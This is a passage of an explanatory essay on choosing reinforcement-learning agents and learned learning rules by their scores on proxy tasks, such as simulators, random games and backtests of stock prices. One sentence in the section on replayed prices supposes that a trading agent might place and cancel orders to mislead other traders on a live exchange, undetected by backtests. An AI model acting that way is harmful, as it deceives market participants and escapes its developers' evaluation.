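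Selection on proxies can still work. In most of those 1,024 cases the right actions follow no pattern, but real tasks share physics, arithmetic and human habits, so there is no reason to think all the cases equally likely. The theorems do imply that good proxy scores never justify confidence by themselves. Confidence also requires an assumption that connects the proxies to the target, such as "a box's weight matters and its colour does not", and the theorems don't help in choosing it.

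### Uncertainty that the proxies hide

The best performer on the proxies can be the wrong choice even when the target comes from the same distribution as the proxies. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an otter-feeding robot that trains in a few zoos and must then find the otters in a new one. The robot can look through the windows of all the enclosures, which succeeds 95 percent of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map that always marks the right enclosure. With practice it reads every training map perfectly, so map reading scores higher, at 100 percent. But if the robot misreads more than 5 percent of new maps, looking through the windows would have been the better choice.

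The map contains everything the robot needs, so in the usual sense the task is *fully observed*. But the robot lacks the skill of reading unfamiliar maps, and a few training zoos don't provide enough information to determine that skill. Ghosh and colleagues treat this gap as a hidden part of the world. In their model, each new episode begins with a random draw from all the worlds still consistent with the training data, and the agent has to act without knowing which one it is in. They call this an *epistemic POMDP*, after the standard model of tasks in which the agent sees only part of the state. If the developers' initial beliefs about the possible worlds are correct, an agent's expected score in this model equals its expected score on new tasks.

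In one experiment, an agent guesses what a picture of clothing shows, loses a point for each wrong guess, and keeps guessing until it is right. A standard reinforcement-learning method produced an agent that always gave the same answer to the same picture, so after one mistake it repeated the mistake until the episode ended. Two variants, one that guessed at random after a first error and one that tried the labels from most to least likely, did better on new pictures. All three agents performed equally well on the training pictures, so their results on these proxy tasks did not show which would do better on new ones.

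The tie can lead to a large loss. Suppose an agent believes that a new picture is a shirt with probability 0.9 and a coat with probability 0.1, and an episode allows 100 guesses. If it always answers "shirt", it loses 10 points on average. If it tries "shirt" and then "coat", it loses 0.1. An agent with no memory does best by guessing at random in proportion to the square roots of the probabilities. Here it would guess "shirt" three times out of four and lose about 0.6.

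So the best agent for new tasks generally has to adapt to what has happened earlier in the episode or, if it has no memory, act partly at random. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that a policy can be optimal in many, but not all, of the possible worlds and still do very badly on average. The best policy may take actions that aren't optimal in any of them, just as looking through windows was second best in every training zoo. Adding randomness everywhere doesn't solve this, because the right amount depends on how unsure the agent should be.

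Their own method, LEEP, trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalises each for departing from the combined policy. It clearly beat PPO, a widely used gradient method, on three of four video games and matched it on the fourth. They picked games where earlier work had found a large generalisation gap, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

A developer choosing among finished agents can partly solve the zookeeper problem by testing them in new zoos, where the robot that looks through windows would beat the map reader. But this works only if such a robot is still among the candidates, and a search that scored candidates on the same few zoos for thousands of rounds would have dropped it long before. Drawing new zoos for every round would protect it.

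### Competence at many goals

A more hopeful argument for proxies is that an agent must know how an environment works to do many different things in it, and that this knowledge should be useful elsewhere. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the first claim. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "world model" for several things, including video generators and learned simulators. In the theorem, the term means estimates of the *transition probabilities* P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′.

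The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe and reach from one another, and with transition probabilities that never change. The agent receives a goal and acts without randomness. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as "reach state *s*, take action *a* there, and arrive in *s*′ next", or a choice between several sequences. Its *depth* *n* is the number of steps in the longest sequence. The agent has a *failure rate* of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth *n*, it succeeds with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. Then anyone who can watch its choices can estimate each transition probability P with an error of at most

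√(2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof gives the agent goals that work like bets. One goal might be to take action *a* in state *s* a hundred times and have *s*′ follow either at most 40 times or more than 40 times. The agent's first action must commit it to one of these outcomes. A competent agent picks the likelier one, and repeating the test with other thresholds shows where its choice switches. If it switches at around 30, then P, the probability that *s*′ follows, is about 0.3. The method needs no access to the agent's internal workings and uses only a small set of simple goals.

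With *n* = 101, δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5, the error is at most 0.075. For a rare transition with P = 0.01, the limit is 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent could treat the transition as impossible. For example, a trading agent could satisfy the theorem's conditions and know nothing about crashes. The theorem also gives no useful limit for goals of depth 1, and Richens and colleagues prove separately that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes can be optimal without any model.

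A small experiment used agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The average error of the recovered model still shrank as the agents mastered deeper goals, at about the rate the theorem gives, so the result does not seem to require competence at every goal.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act at random, provided δ is below one half, and to environments that the agent sees only in part. Under the second extension, an agent that does well must encode the transition probabilities between states even if all states look identical. This is because the goals refer to the true states and have no time limit, so after its first choice the agent can do no better than wander at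 random, and it may reach a goal without noticing. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for slowness might make the result false. Nearly every practical task penalizes slowness, so the second extension is weak support for applying the theorem to markets or factories.

This helps the third premise most when the proxies and the target share one environment and differ only in the goal, as when a robot that has learned to fetch tools must fetch boxes in the same room. The theorem recovers a model of the proxy environment, so if a simulator has the friction wrong, an agent that excels there has an accurate model of the wrong friction. Richens and colleagues combine their theorem with earlier work to conclude that adapting to a new environment takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to a new goal, because the agent has to know which variables cause which. They also say that where nobody can learn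 a good model in advance, the agent will have to do some of its learning online.

The theorem's conditions are also stricter than those most selection processes impose. Evolving an agent for one score per game doesn't test its competence at other goals in that game. And even if an observer could extract a good model from the agent's policy, the agent might not use one to plan, so the theorem doesn't show that it would succeed at a goal outside the set on which it is competent.

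### Inside and outside the training range

*Learning to Adapt* (Naveen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests the favourable case directly by training a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, to follow flight paths. Only the path changed, not the drone's physics. The paper describes each path as a weighted sum of standard polynomial curves, so we can tell exactly which new paths lie within the *span* of the training paths, meaning that they are weighted sums of those paths. Its method, RepMT, learns one description of the drone's dynamics for all paths and a separate set of weights for each path. The table gives average success rates over five training runs. SAC is a standard reinforcement-learning method.

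| Paths | RepMT | SAC |
|---|---|---|
| Training paths | 100% | 60% |
| New paths inside the span | 100% | 60% |
| New paths outside the span | 53.3% | 26.7% |
| Outside the span, after further training there | 100% | 40% |

Inside the span, performance on the training paths perfectly predicted performance on new paths, and all five RepMT runs scored 100 percent on both. Outside it, the runs averaged 53.3 percent with a standard deviation of 50.6 points, so some handled the new paths and others failed almost entirely. The runs differed only in their random seeds, and no success rate from inside the span could have shown which one to deploy. Further training on the outside paths, with a tenth of the original budget, brought all five to 100 percent.

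Algebra can determine the span of a set of polynomials, but there is no comparable way to tell whether next year's market lies within the span of the last ten years' prices. The drone never left the simulator, so the simulator's physics was exactly right throughout. The study supports the third premise where developers can describe the range of tasks precisely and know that the target lies within it.

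### Measuring whether a proxy is useful

Where developers can't describe the range, they can try to measure how good a proxy is. Courchesne, Censi and Paull (2021), in *On Assessing the Usefulness of Proxy Domains*, distinguish two uses for a proxy. A good *predictor* ranks agents in the order they would have on the target, while a good *teacher* reduces the target data an agent needs to learn. They argue against judging a simulator by how realistic its output looks, because only the features that matter for the task have to be right.

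To score a predictor, they check whether each pair of agents ranks in the same order in the simulator as on the real robot, then add up the disagreements. They tried this with ten controllers contestants had submitted for driving small robots around a model town, judged by distance travelled and time without a crash. When they varied the simulator's setting for how far the wheels pull to one side, the disagreement was lowest at the true value. The same measure suggested that the simulator blurred its camera images too much.

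Teaching value turned out quite differently. An agent trained only on the real robot needed 9,000 labelled images to reach a score of about 55 seconds of good driving. Courchesne and colleagues then trained agents first in three versions of the simulator that differed in camera angle:

| First trained in | Score on the real robot with no real images | Real images needed to reach full performance |
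|---|---|---|
| No simulator | 0 | 9,000 |
| Simulator, camera at 3° | 4.0 | 1,000 |
| Simulator, camera at 19° | 47.4 | 250 |
| Simulator, camera at 35° | 5.4 | 750 |

The agent trained in the simulator with the camera at 3° could hardly drive, but training in that simulator still cut the need for real data to a ninth. Many reports of successful transfer describe this kind of benefit, where the agent trains on a proxy and then gets some training on the target. The third premise concerns an agent that moves from the proxies to the target without further training, so it requires proxies that predict performance on the target. A proxy's usefulness for training is little evidence that it does.

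The ranking measure has a weakness when the candidates come from a search. A simulator that correctly ranks ten controllers that people built may still rank an evolved controller first because it exploits the simulator's errors. Running the measure again on the search's finalists would be safer.

Developers can also choose which proxy tasks to include. Luna Gutierrez and Leonetti (2020), in *Information-theoretic Task Selection for Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, start with a pool of training tasks and five validation tasks from the target distribution. Their algorithm first trains an agent to completion on each task in the pool. It keeps a task if it passes two tests:

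- Difference: the agent trained on it behaves differently enough from the agents trained on the tasks already kept. The algorithm compares how likely each agent is to take each action in situations from the validation tasks.
- Relevance: when that agent practises briefly on at least one validation task, its choices become less random on average, which the algorithm takes as a sign that it has learned something.

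They tried this in six settings, including balancing a pole on a cart, controlling walking robots, and scheduling electrical devices with recorded data from real buildings. In all six, agents trained on the selected tasks did better on new tasks than agents trained on the whole pool. Using either test alone worked less well in the two settings where they checked. In some cases, training on only the five validation tasks worked about as well as training on the full pool of 24 to 60.

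This doesn't contradict the bound, where a larger *n* always helps, because the bound assumes each new task is an independent draw from the distribution that matters. A near-copy of an existing task adds almost nothing, and an irrelevant task shifts the average towards skills the target task doesn't require. But the relevance test is crude, because an agent can become more consistent by settling into a bad habit.

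Both ways of checking proxies require running agents on some target tasks. Courchesne and colleagues had to run ten controllers on the real robot, and Luna Gutierrez and Leonetti needed five tasks from the target distribution on which agents could practise. That is far less testing than a search would use, and a robotics laboratory can manage it. A trading firm would struggle to test even ten agents, because telling two good ones apart on a live market can take years.

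## Selecting a learning rule instead of a fixed policy

Ofer proposed selecting a system by how well it learns the proxy tasks. The selected system then doesn't need to know in advance how to act on the target task, as long as it can learn that task quickly enough.

Researchers call this *meta-reinforcement learning*. According to *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023), the usual aim is a policy that can adapt to any new task from some distribution with as little data as possible. An agent learns within one task in an *inner loop*, while an *outer loop* compares the results over many tasks and adjusts whatever controls the learning.

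### Three things a search can select

A bandit problem with two slot machines shows what the outer loop can produce. One machine pays a dollar on 80 percent of pulls and the other on 20 percent. After 100 pulls, the casino swaps their odds without telling anyone.

A *fixed policy* always does the same thing in the same situation. If the left machine was better on every proxy task, the best candidate on those tasks is "always pull left", which earns 80 cents a pull. After the swap, it still pulls left every time and earns 20 cents a pull.

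A *policy with memory* also has fixed parameters, but its actions depend on what has happened so far. A simple one stays at a machine after a win and switches to the other after a loss. It stays at the better machine with probability 0.8 and leaves the worse one with probability 0.8. Its next pull is therefore on the better machine 80 percent of the time, whichever machine it is at now, so it earns an average of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 dollars a pull. It returns to that rate one pull after the swap.

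A *learning rule* changes the agent itself. Suppose an agent has an estimate *Q* of what each machine pays, and pulls the machine with the higher estimate 95 percent of the time and the other one 5 percent of the time. When a machine pays *r*, the rule updates that machine's estimate:

*Q* ← *Q* + α(*r* − *Q*).

The outer loop selects α, the step size. If α is 1/*n* on a machine's *n*th pull, *Q* is the average of all the machine's payouts so far. A constant α of 0.1 gives more weight to recent payouts. The table assumes average luck and correct estimates when the swap happens.

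| What the search selected | Average before the swap | Pulls needed to recover | Winnings in the 100 pulls after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy | $0.80 | never recovers | $20 |
| Policy with memory | $0.68 | 1 | $68 |
| Learning rule, plain average | $0.77 | 100 | $23 |
| Learning rule, α = 0.1 | $0.77 | 22 | $65 |

If the left machine were always the better one on the proxies, a search would rank the fixed policy first and the policy with memory last. If the machines swapped every 100 pulls, that order would be nearly reversed. If they swapped every 1,000 pulls, the rule with α = 0.1 would do best, earning about $758 per 1,000 pulls against $680 for the policy with memory. So selecting something that learns still requires proxies that resemble the target in how often things change. A firm may not know that rate any better than it knows next year's prices.

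The policy with memory is usually a neural network whose internal state carries information from one step to the next. In RL², the standard method, the outer loop changes the network's weights only once every *K* episodes on a task, as *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. The internal state carries over between those episodes, and *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) notes that it is reset only when the task changes. Because the outer loop optimizes total reward over all *K* episodes, the network does best if it explores early and uses what it finds later. *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners* describes networks trained this way that play four slot machines with drifting payouts. Their weights are frozen during the test, so they adapt only through their internal state. Google DeepMind's AdA, an agent for simulated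 3D worlds, is a much larger policy of this kind.

In the bandit problem, an estimate is both a memory and a parameter, so the difference between a policy with memory and a learning rule looks small. It matters more when the task's inputs or actions change. "Move to the other machine after a loss" doesn't specify where to go if there are ten machines, while the update formula works for any number. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) makes the same criticism of RL², that it doesn't separate the agent from the algorithm, so what it learns is tied to one network design. A rule that uses only rewards and the agent's own outputs can train agents with different inputs and actions.

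The disadvantage is that each new agent starts untrained and has to make its mistakes on the target task, where they may have serious consequences.

### How DiscoRL finds a rule

The best-known learned rules come from DiscoRL, a Google DeepMind system that Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) describe in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, published in *Nature*. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm is a set of equations that researchers wrote down. DiscoRL replaces the central equations with a neural network, the *meta-network*, and trains it as follows:

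1. The system creates a large population of agents and gives each one its own environment. Each agent is a neural network that outputs action probabilities and several predictions. Some predictions have a meaning that the researchers chose, such as the value of an action. Others start with no meaning at all.
2. The agents act, and the meta-network receives their actions, rewards and predictions. It outputs targets, which are the action probabilities and predictions that each agent should have produced.
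3. Each agent's parameters move a little towards its targets. The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first these updates are useless.
4. After several updates, the system measures how much reward the agents now collect. It then works backwards through the updates to calculate how a small change to the meta-network would have changed that reward. This is the *meta-gradient*.
5. The system averages the meta-gradients over the population, adjusts the meta-network, and continues. An agent that reaches the end of its allotted lifetime is replaced by an untrained one.
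6. When the search is over, the researchers freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents.

A small example shows how the fourth step works. Suppose an agent has a single parameter θ, which starts at 0, and its reward is −(θ − 3)². The rule changes θ to θ′ = θ + 2η, where η is the rule's only adjustable number. With η = 0.5, θ′ is 1 and the reward is −4. The chain rule gives the meta-gradient:

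d*R*/dη = −2(θ′ − 3) × 2 = 8.

The meta-gradient is positive, so a larger η would have helped. If the outer loop adds 0.05 times the meta-gradient to η, η becomes 0.9, and the next agent that starts from θ = 0 reaches θ′ = 1.8 and a reward of −1.44. If a second agent in another environment did best at θ = 0.5, its meta-gradient would be −2, and the average over the two agents would be 3. The outer loop would still increase η, but by less.

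DiscoRL's population of agents doesn't evolve. The agents don't compete or copy one another as agents do in population-based training, and the outer loop follows a gradient. This fits Demski's view that gradient training could do the same job as evolution in Ofer's scheme. But computing the gradient through an agent's whole lifetime takes too much memory, so the 2020 version of the method computed it over only a short window of updates. The meta-gradient therefore leaves out any benefit of the rule that appears after the window ends. An evolution strategy avoids this limit if it scores each rule by the trained agent's final performance.

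### What DiscoRL's rules can do

Junhyuk Oh, Iurii Kemaev and colleagues found one rule, Disco57, using the 57 games of the usual Atari benchmark. They then tested it on two collections of tasks that the search had not used: ProcGen, which has games with randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30, which has tasks in 3D worlds. They later added both collections to the search and found a second rule, Disco103, named for its 103 environments. Both rules also trained agents on Crafter (a survival game), NetHack (a dungeon game) and Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes), which neither search had used. According to the paper, the rules beat or came close to the best existing methods on several of these benchmarks. They also worked for agents with many more parameters and much more training data than the agents used in the search.

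The search for Disco57 used the Atari games, so only the tests on ProcGen and the later benchmarks bear on the third premise. Those tests are called "zero-shot" because the rule stays the same, but a new agent still trains on each new game, with as many resets as it needs. The tests therefore measure whether a learning rule carries over to new games, which is an easier problem than the one facing an agent that gets a single run on its target.

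The search also took a lot of computation. Finding Disco103 used 2,048 of Google's TPUv3 processor cores for 60 hours, or about 123,000 core-hours. Disco57 reached its best form after about 600 million steps on each Atari game, or about 34 billion steps in all. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, quotes these figures from the *Nature* paper and adds that each agent in the search ran for between 20 million and 200 million steps. Scoring a rule takes far more computation than scoring a fixed policy, which only has to play, because the rule must be used to train an agent.

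Oh, Kemaev and their colleagues also found that the rule improved as the search used more environments, more varied and complex ones, and more experience overall. This is encouraging for a firm choosing proxies, but the 46 environments added between Disco57 and Disco103 were also harder and of new kinds, so the firm can't tell from that comparison whether to look for more tasks or for better ones.

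### Which tasks to learn from

Earlier work on simpler tasks gives a clearer answer. Oh, Hessel and colleagues described DiscoRL's precursor, Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), in a 2020 paper. Its rule is a network that processes a stretch of an agent's experience backwards, so later rewards can affect the targets for earlier actions. At each step its inputs are the reward, whether the episode ended, how heavily the task discounts later rewards, how likely the agent was to take the action it took, and the agent's predictions. The rule receives no information about what the agent observed or which actions were available, so it can train agents that have nothing in common, such as one on a small grid and one on Atari.

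The search used only toy tasks, five variations of each of three kinds. In two kinds the agent collects objects on a small grid, and in the third its first action determines the reward at the end of the episode. Agents trained with LPG then played Atari games and scored above human level on 14 of them. Overall, LPG was still behind A2C, a standard algorithm designed by people, though it beat A2C on a few Atari games and on most of the toy tasks. Each agent also outputs 30 numbers to which the researchers gave no meaning. Under LPG, these came to encode how much reward the agent could expect from each position, which is a basic idea in the field.

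To get these results, Oh and colleagues had to choose settings such as the learning rate by hand for the new environments, as researchers do for ordinary algorithms. This normally takes several training runs on the target, which the first premise rules out.

LPG did better on Atari as the number of toy tasks grew, and the tasks with delayed rewards helped most. But Jackson, Jiang and colleagues (2023) object in *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* that this evidence came from three sets of tasks that differed in both number and kind. They isolated the effect of the number of tasks by training LPG on smaller and larger random samples of grid worlds and testing it on MinAtar, a simplified version of four or five Atari games. Training on more grid worlds improved the results, but five grid worlds that people had designed to be instructive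 gave better results than 64 random ones.

Jackson and colleagues' own method, GROOVE, chooses tasks automatically. It trains two agents on each task, one with the learned rule and one with a standard algorithm such as A2C, and measures how far the learned rule falls behind. If A2C scores 0.9 and the learned rule 0.4, the gap is 0.5, and the search is likely to use the task again. The gap is 0 on an impossible task, where both score 0, and on a task that both master. GROOVE uses the gap because picking the tasks on which the rule does worst would fill the search with impossible ones.

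Using the same grid worlds, GROOVE beat LPG on 39 Atari games, lost on 17 and tied on one. It was still worse than the best algorithms designed by people. Measuring the gap against A2C worked better than measuring it against perfect play. Jackson and colleagues suggest that measuring against perfect play favors tasks that no algorithm could learn in the time available. The method assumes that a decent algorithm already exists for the proxies, so it identifies what a new rule still lacks compared with an old one. How the method would find tasks that no known algorithm handles well is less clear.

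### Learning from random tasks

GREMLIN, which Gaspard published in November 2026, uses no human-designed tasks. Each of its games is a set of neural networks with random weights. The game's state is a list of 32 numbers, and the agent has four actions. One network determines how an action changes the state, a second determines the favoured action in each state, and a third scores the resulting state. Each game lasts 128 steps.

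Most random networks make poor games, so Gaspard screened them. A game passed only if agents trained with a standard algorithm clearly did better than always repeating one action or one fixed sequence of actions. From the first 48 games that passed, Gaspard chose 16 and ran DiscoRL's procedure on them, starting with a random meta-network. The search took 616 hours of GPU time and 224.8 million steps, about 1/150 as many steps as Disco57 needed.

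Gaspard then tested the frozen rule on 26 games: the sixteen from the search, four unused random games that had passed the same screening, and six designed by people. On all 26, agents trained with the rule did better than agents trained with the meta-network's initial random weights. Gaspard also compared the rule with DQN, a standard algorithm that learns to estimate the future reward of each action. On the four unused random games, the rule achieved on average 96 percent of DQN's improvement over random play, but on the games designed by people it did much worse. The table gives scores after 4 million steps, averaged over five agents.

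| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Q*bert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

The bounds on transfer would lead us to expect this pattern, since the four unused games came from the same generator as the sixteen. Gaspard points out that the random games give a reward at every step and end quickly. In Acrobot, an agent has to swing a jointed arm to build up momentum before it can reach the goal, and the random games may contain few problems of that kind. The rule is also unreliable. In Space Invaders, three of its five agents scored between 271 and 284, close to DQN's average, while the other two scored 19 and 34. These results all come from a single search, so another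 set of sixteen games might produce a better or worse rule.

Disco103 did worse than DQN, which is more than ten years old, on four of the six games, including Acrobot and LunarLander, the only two that aren't Atari games. DeepMind had found the rule using large agents that learned from images and had at least 20 million steps, while the agents in this test were small, read the game's memory directly, and had 4 million steps. But a firm's target may well differ from the proxies in just this way, so the result is still informative.

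The amount of experience these agents needed is a bigger obstacle for the proposal. GREMLIN's agents almost always failed at Acrobot after 500,000 steps, but four out of five had learned to reach the goal by 4 million. A simulator can easily produce that many steps, but an agent that makes one trading decision a minute during a 6.5-hour trading day would need about 40 years to make 4 million decisions.

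### Other ways to search for a rule

An outer loop can also use evolution, or a language model that writes candidate rules as code. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, compared several approaches on the same problems. Each learned rule replaced one part of a reinforcement-learning algorithm, such as the formula that limits how far a policy may change in one update. They tried:

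- training a neural network as the rule, mostly with an evolution strategy;
- training a second network to imitate the first, which can smooth out its quirks;
- fitting a readable formula to the first network's behaviour;
- having OpenAI's o3-mini, a language model, propose rules in code, try them, and revise them.

The language model's rules usually did best on environments not used in the search, provided the rule had only a few, easily understood inputs. Such systems also typically test only tens of candidates, while one earlier search over formulas tested 30,000. For the formula that limits policy changes, the language model's proposals did worst on the training tasks but best on new ones. Goldie and colleagues were not surprised, because the proposals stayed close to PPO, the human-designed algorithm they started from. The proposals in effect drew on what researchers had already learned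 from many other tasks, and a rule that differs little from a well-tested algorithm is unlikely to overfit much.

The language model failed badly on a more complicated rule with many inputs, where only the trained neural networks worked well. This finding may already be out of date, since o3-mini is far weaker than the models of late 2026. Goldie and colleagues also tuned the learning rate of the language model's rules for each test environment, so those rules too had some help from the target, a problem with the comparison that better models will not fix. The team ran each search only once because of the expense.

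A more recent system, *RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026), has a language model edit the code of three standard algorithms (SAC, PPO and DQN). It tries edits to single components before changing several together. It gives every candidate a short training run, gives longer runs to the promising ones, and trains only five finalists in full. For one group of tasks, this shortened a search from an estimated 1,330 GPU-hours to 87.

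The evolved programs beat the originals on all 26 combinations of task and algorithm, with a median gain of 39.8 percent for SAC, 83.6 percent for PPO and 32.1 percent for DQN. However, much of the gain seems to come from making up for weak starting code. When Li and colleagues started from good public versions of SAC on nine of the tasks, the median gain was 2.6 percent. The winner's curse also applies, because the reported scores come from the same runs used to pick the best of the five finalists, and each finalist usually had only three training runs. On one robot task, the evolved program's average score was 141 times the original's because of a single run. Its three runs scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9, so two of them fell below the original's average of 6.8.

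Also, most of these gains were measured on the task used in the search. Li and colleagues report that some programs carry over to other tasks, but the headline figures are for programs selected by their results on the target task. Selecting them this way is possible here only because the target is a simulator.

### A partner that also learns

All the rules above were found in environments where nothing else was learning, but in many target tasks, others learn too. Traders change their strategies when a new trader appears, and people who work with a robot adjust to its habits, so an agent's learning changes the task it is learning.

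Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, tested Disco103 in simulated tasks for teams of two or more. The usual measure, how much a team's score rises during training, can't tell who improved. So they saved both the agent and its partner before and after training and tested every combination. Let *J*₀₀ be the score of the untrained pair, *J*₁₁ the score of the trained pair, *J*₁₀ the score of the trained agent with the untrained partner, and *J*₀₁ the reverse. Then

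*J*₁₁ − *J*₀₀ = (*J*₁₀ − *J*₀₀) + (*J*₀₁ − *J*₀₀) + (*J*₁₁ − *J*₁₀ − *J*₀₁ + *J*₀₀).

The first bracket is what the agent gained by itself, the second is what the partner gained by itself, and the third is what they gained by adapting to each other. In a task where agents have to reach separate landmarks, the team's score rose by 1.066 after a short training period. The agent's own part of this was −0.119, which means it had become slightly worse at the task, but the team's score didn't show the decline because its partner had learned.

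With eight times as much training, Disco103 overtook MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams, scoring 1.83 to MAPPO's 1.74. But the score includes credit for getting close to the landmarks, and teams trained with MAPPO completed the task 95 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for Disco103. With partners they hadn't trained with, the figures were 95 and 46 percent. Luo and Li present the higher score as a reversal in Disco103's favour, but a firm that needed the task completed would choose MAPPO.

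The order was different in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen. MAPPO's agents scored 18.5 with their own partners but only 3.0 with unfamiliar ones, whom they kept bumping into or blocking. Disco103's agents scored much better with unfamiliar partners, at 10.0, but not because training had improved them. Some of these partners could run the kitchen almost by themselves, and MAPPO's agents had scored 9.8 points higher with unfamiliar partners before training than after it. Disco103's change over training was 6.4 points better than MAPPO's, which still implies a loss of about 3.4 points.

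The obvious remedy is to include learning partners in the proxy tasks. Luo and Li tried this on a small scale by training Disco103 for another 512 outer-loop updates on tasks with a partner that was also learning. They then used the adjusted rules to train new agents in the landmark task and in Overcooked. When agent and partner learned together, the original Disco103 had a higher average gain with unfamiliar partners than any adjusted rule in both tasks, although the differences in Overcooked could be due to chance. The 512 updates were a brief addition to a long search, so the experiment does not show what rule would result if the whole search had included other learners.

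## Past stock prices as proxy tasks

Past stock prices, Ofer's first example of a proxy, are convenient because decades of daily prices fit on a laptop, a program can replay them thousands of times, and every candidate can be tested on the same prices. Investors call such a replay a *backtest*. The program goes through the record one day at a time, gives the strategy only the information traders had by then, and adds up the profit its trades would have made.

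*Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) describes a popular strategy of holding a stock whenever its average price over the last *m* days is above its average over the last *n* days, where *m* is smaller than *n*. To tune the strategy, someone only has to try different values of *m* and *n* and keep the pair with the best backtest.

Total profit would be a poor fitness metric, because an agent could raise it by borrowing money and making larger bets. Investors usually prefer the *Sharpe ratio*, which divides the average return by its variability:

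SR = (μ/σ) √*q*.

Here μ is the average return per period above that of a safe asset such as a government note, σ is the standard deviation of those returns, and *q* is the number of periods in a year. If a strategy beats the safe asset by 0.05 percent a day on average, with a standard deviation of 1 percent, its Sharpe ratio is 0.05 × √252, or about 0.8. Doubling every bet doubles both μ and σ, so the ratio stays the same.

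### Prices that do not react

Replayed prices don't respond to the agent's own trades. Demski raised this objection, though in 2019 Demski thought this was mostly fine. It matters more for larger trades. Under a common rule, an order moves the price by the stock's daily volatility times the square root of the order's share of daily volume. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) includes this cost in a benchmark for trading agents.

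Suppose a backtest shows a gain of 10 basis points (0.10 percent) per trade in a stock with a daily volatility of 2 percent. An order for 1 percent of the day's volume moves the price by 2% × √0.01 = 0.2%, or 20 basis points. The gain of 10 basis points becomes a loss of 10, before the cost of selling. An order a quarter of that size would break even. Total profit is highest at about 0.11 percent of daily volume, where the agent keeps 3.3 of the 10 basis points. So even a real pattern in the prices may yield only a small total profit.

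The charge hardly matters for a small account in a busy market. A $10,000 order in an equally volatile stock that trades $1 billion a day would cost less than 1 basis point.

This charge corrects the price of each trade but leaves the rest of the record unchanged. Nobody in a replay notices a large order, copies it or trades against it. An agent would gain nothing in a backtest by placing and cancelling orders to mislead other traders, so its score would not show whether it might do this on a live exchange. Practice accounts that follow live prices have the same limitation. *LiveMACE* (2026) gives each agent an account that nobody can reset, but the agents' actions still don't affect the market.

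In a simulated market, prices can respond to trades. *Selection mechanisms affect volatility in evolving markets* (Dewhurst, Arnold and Van Oort, 2019) describes one with 100 traders and a single stock. The traders offer to buy or sell random numbers of shares at random prices near the last price, and an hourly auction sets the new price where supply meets demand. About once a simulated day, the program removes some traders, mainly unprofitable ones, and gives most of their replacements settings drawn from the survivors.

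A candidate in this market would move the price, but how far depends on what the developers assume about the other traders. These traders never read news and never learn. Even the rule for removing traders matters. When the program always removed the least profitable tenth, average profits were about ten times as high as under the next most profitable rule. The developers wanted the simulator to model how traders respond to large orders. Its prices fluctuate roughly as real ones do, but that doesn't show that its traders would respond to such orders as real traders would.

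### Many strategies, one history

Even a strategy that trades too little to move any price can get the best backtest result by luck. The winner's curse is severe here because the price record is short and developers can't generate more of it.

A worthless strategy has a true Sharpe ratio of 0, but its measured ratio varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1 over one year and about 1/√*y* over *y* years. Using hourly instead of daily returns doesn't reduce this error. Bailey and colleagues use this to estimate the highest ratio to expect among several worthless strategies. For ten independent strategies and one year of data, their approximation gives 1.57 (the exact figure is 1.54). The expected highest ratio reaches about 1 with seven strategies on two years of data, or with 45 on five years. For comparison, the long-run ratio of the US stock market is roughly 0.4.

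They add that anyone who tries more than 45 strategies on five years of data is "almost guaranteed" to find a worthless one with a ratio of 1. This is too strong, because the best of 45 worthless strategies reaches 1 on average, and only about 44 percent of such searches would find one that high. But an evolutionary search tries far more than 45. With 100,000 independent worthless candidates and five years of prices, the winner's ratio would be about 2, and lowering it to 1 would take about 19 years of prices.

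Candidates in a real search resemble one another, which reduces how much picking the best one inflates its result. Bailey and colleagues generated about four years of daily prices at random and tried 8,800 versions of a monthly trading rule, varying the day of the month to trade, how long to hold, when to cut losses, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best version bought on the 11th business day and held for four days. Its Sharpe ratio was 1.27, and by a test that ignored the other 8,799 versions, the chance of a true ratio below zero was less than 1 percent. The best of 8,800 independent rules should have reached about 1.9, while the best of about 100 would have reached 1.27. The overlap between the rules had therefore removed much of the inflation, but random data still produced a convincing result.

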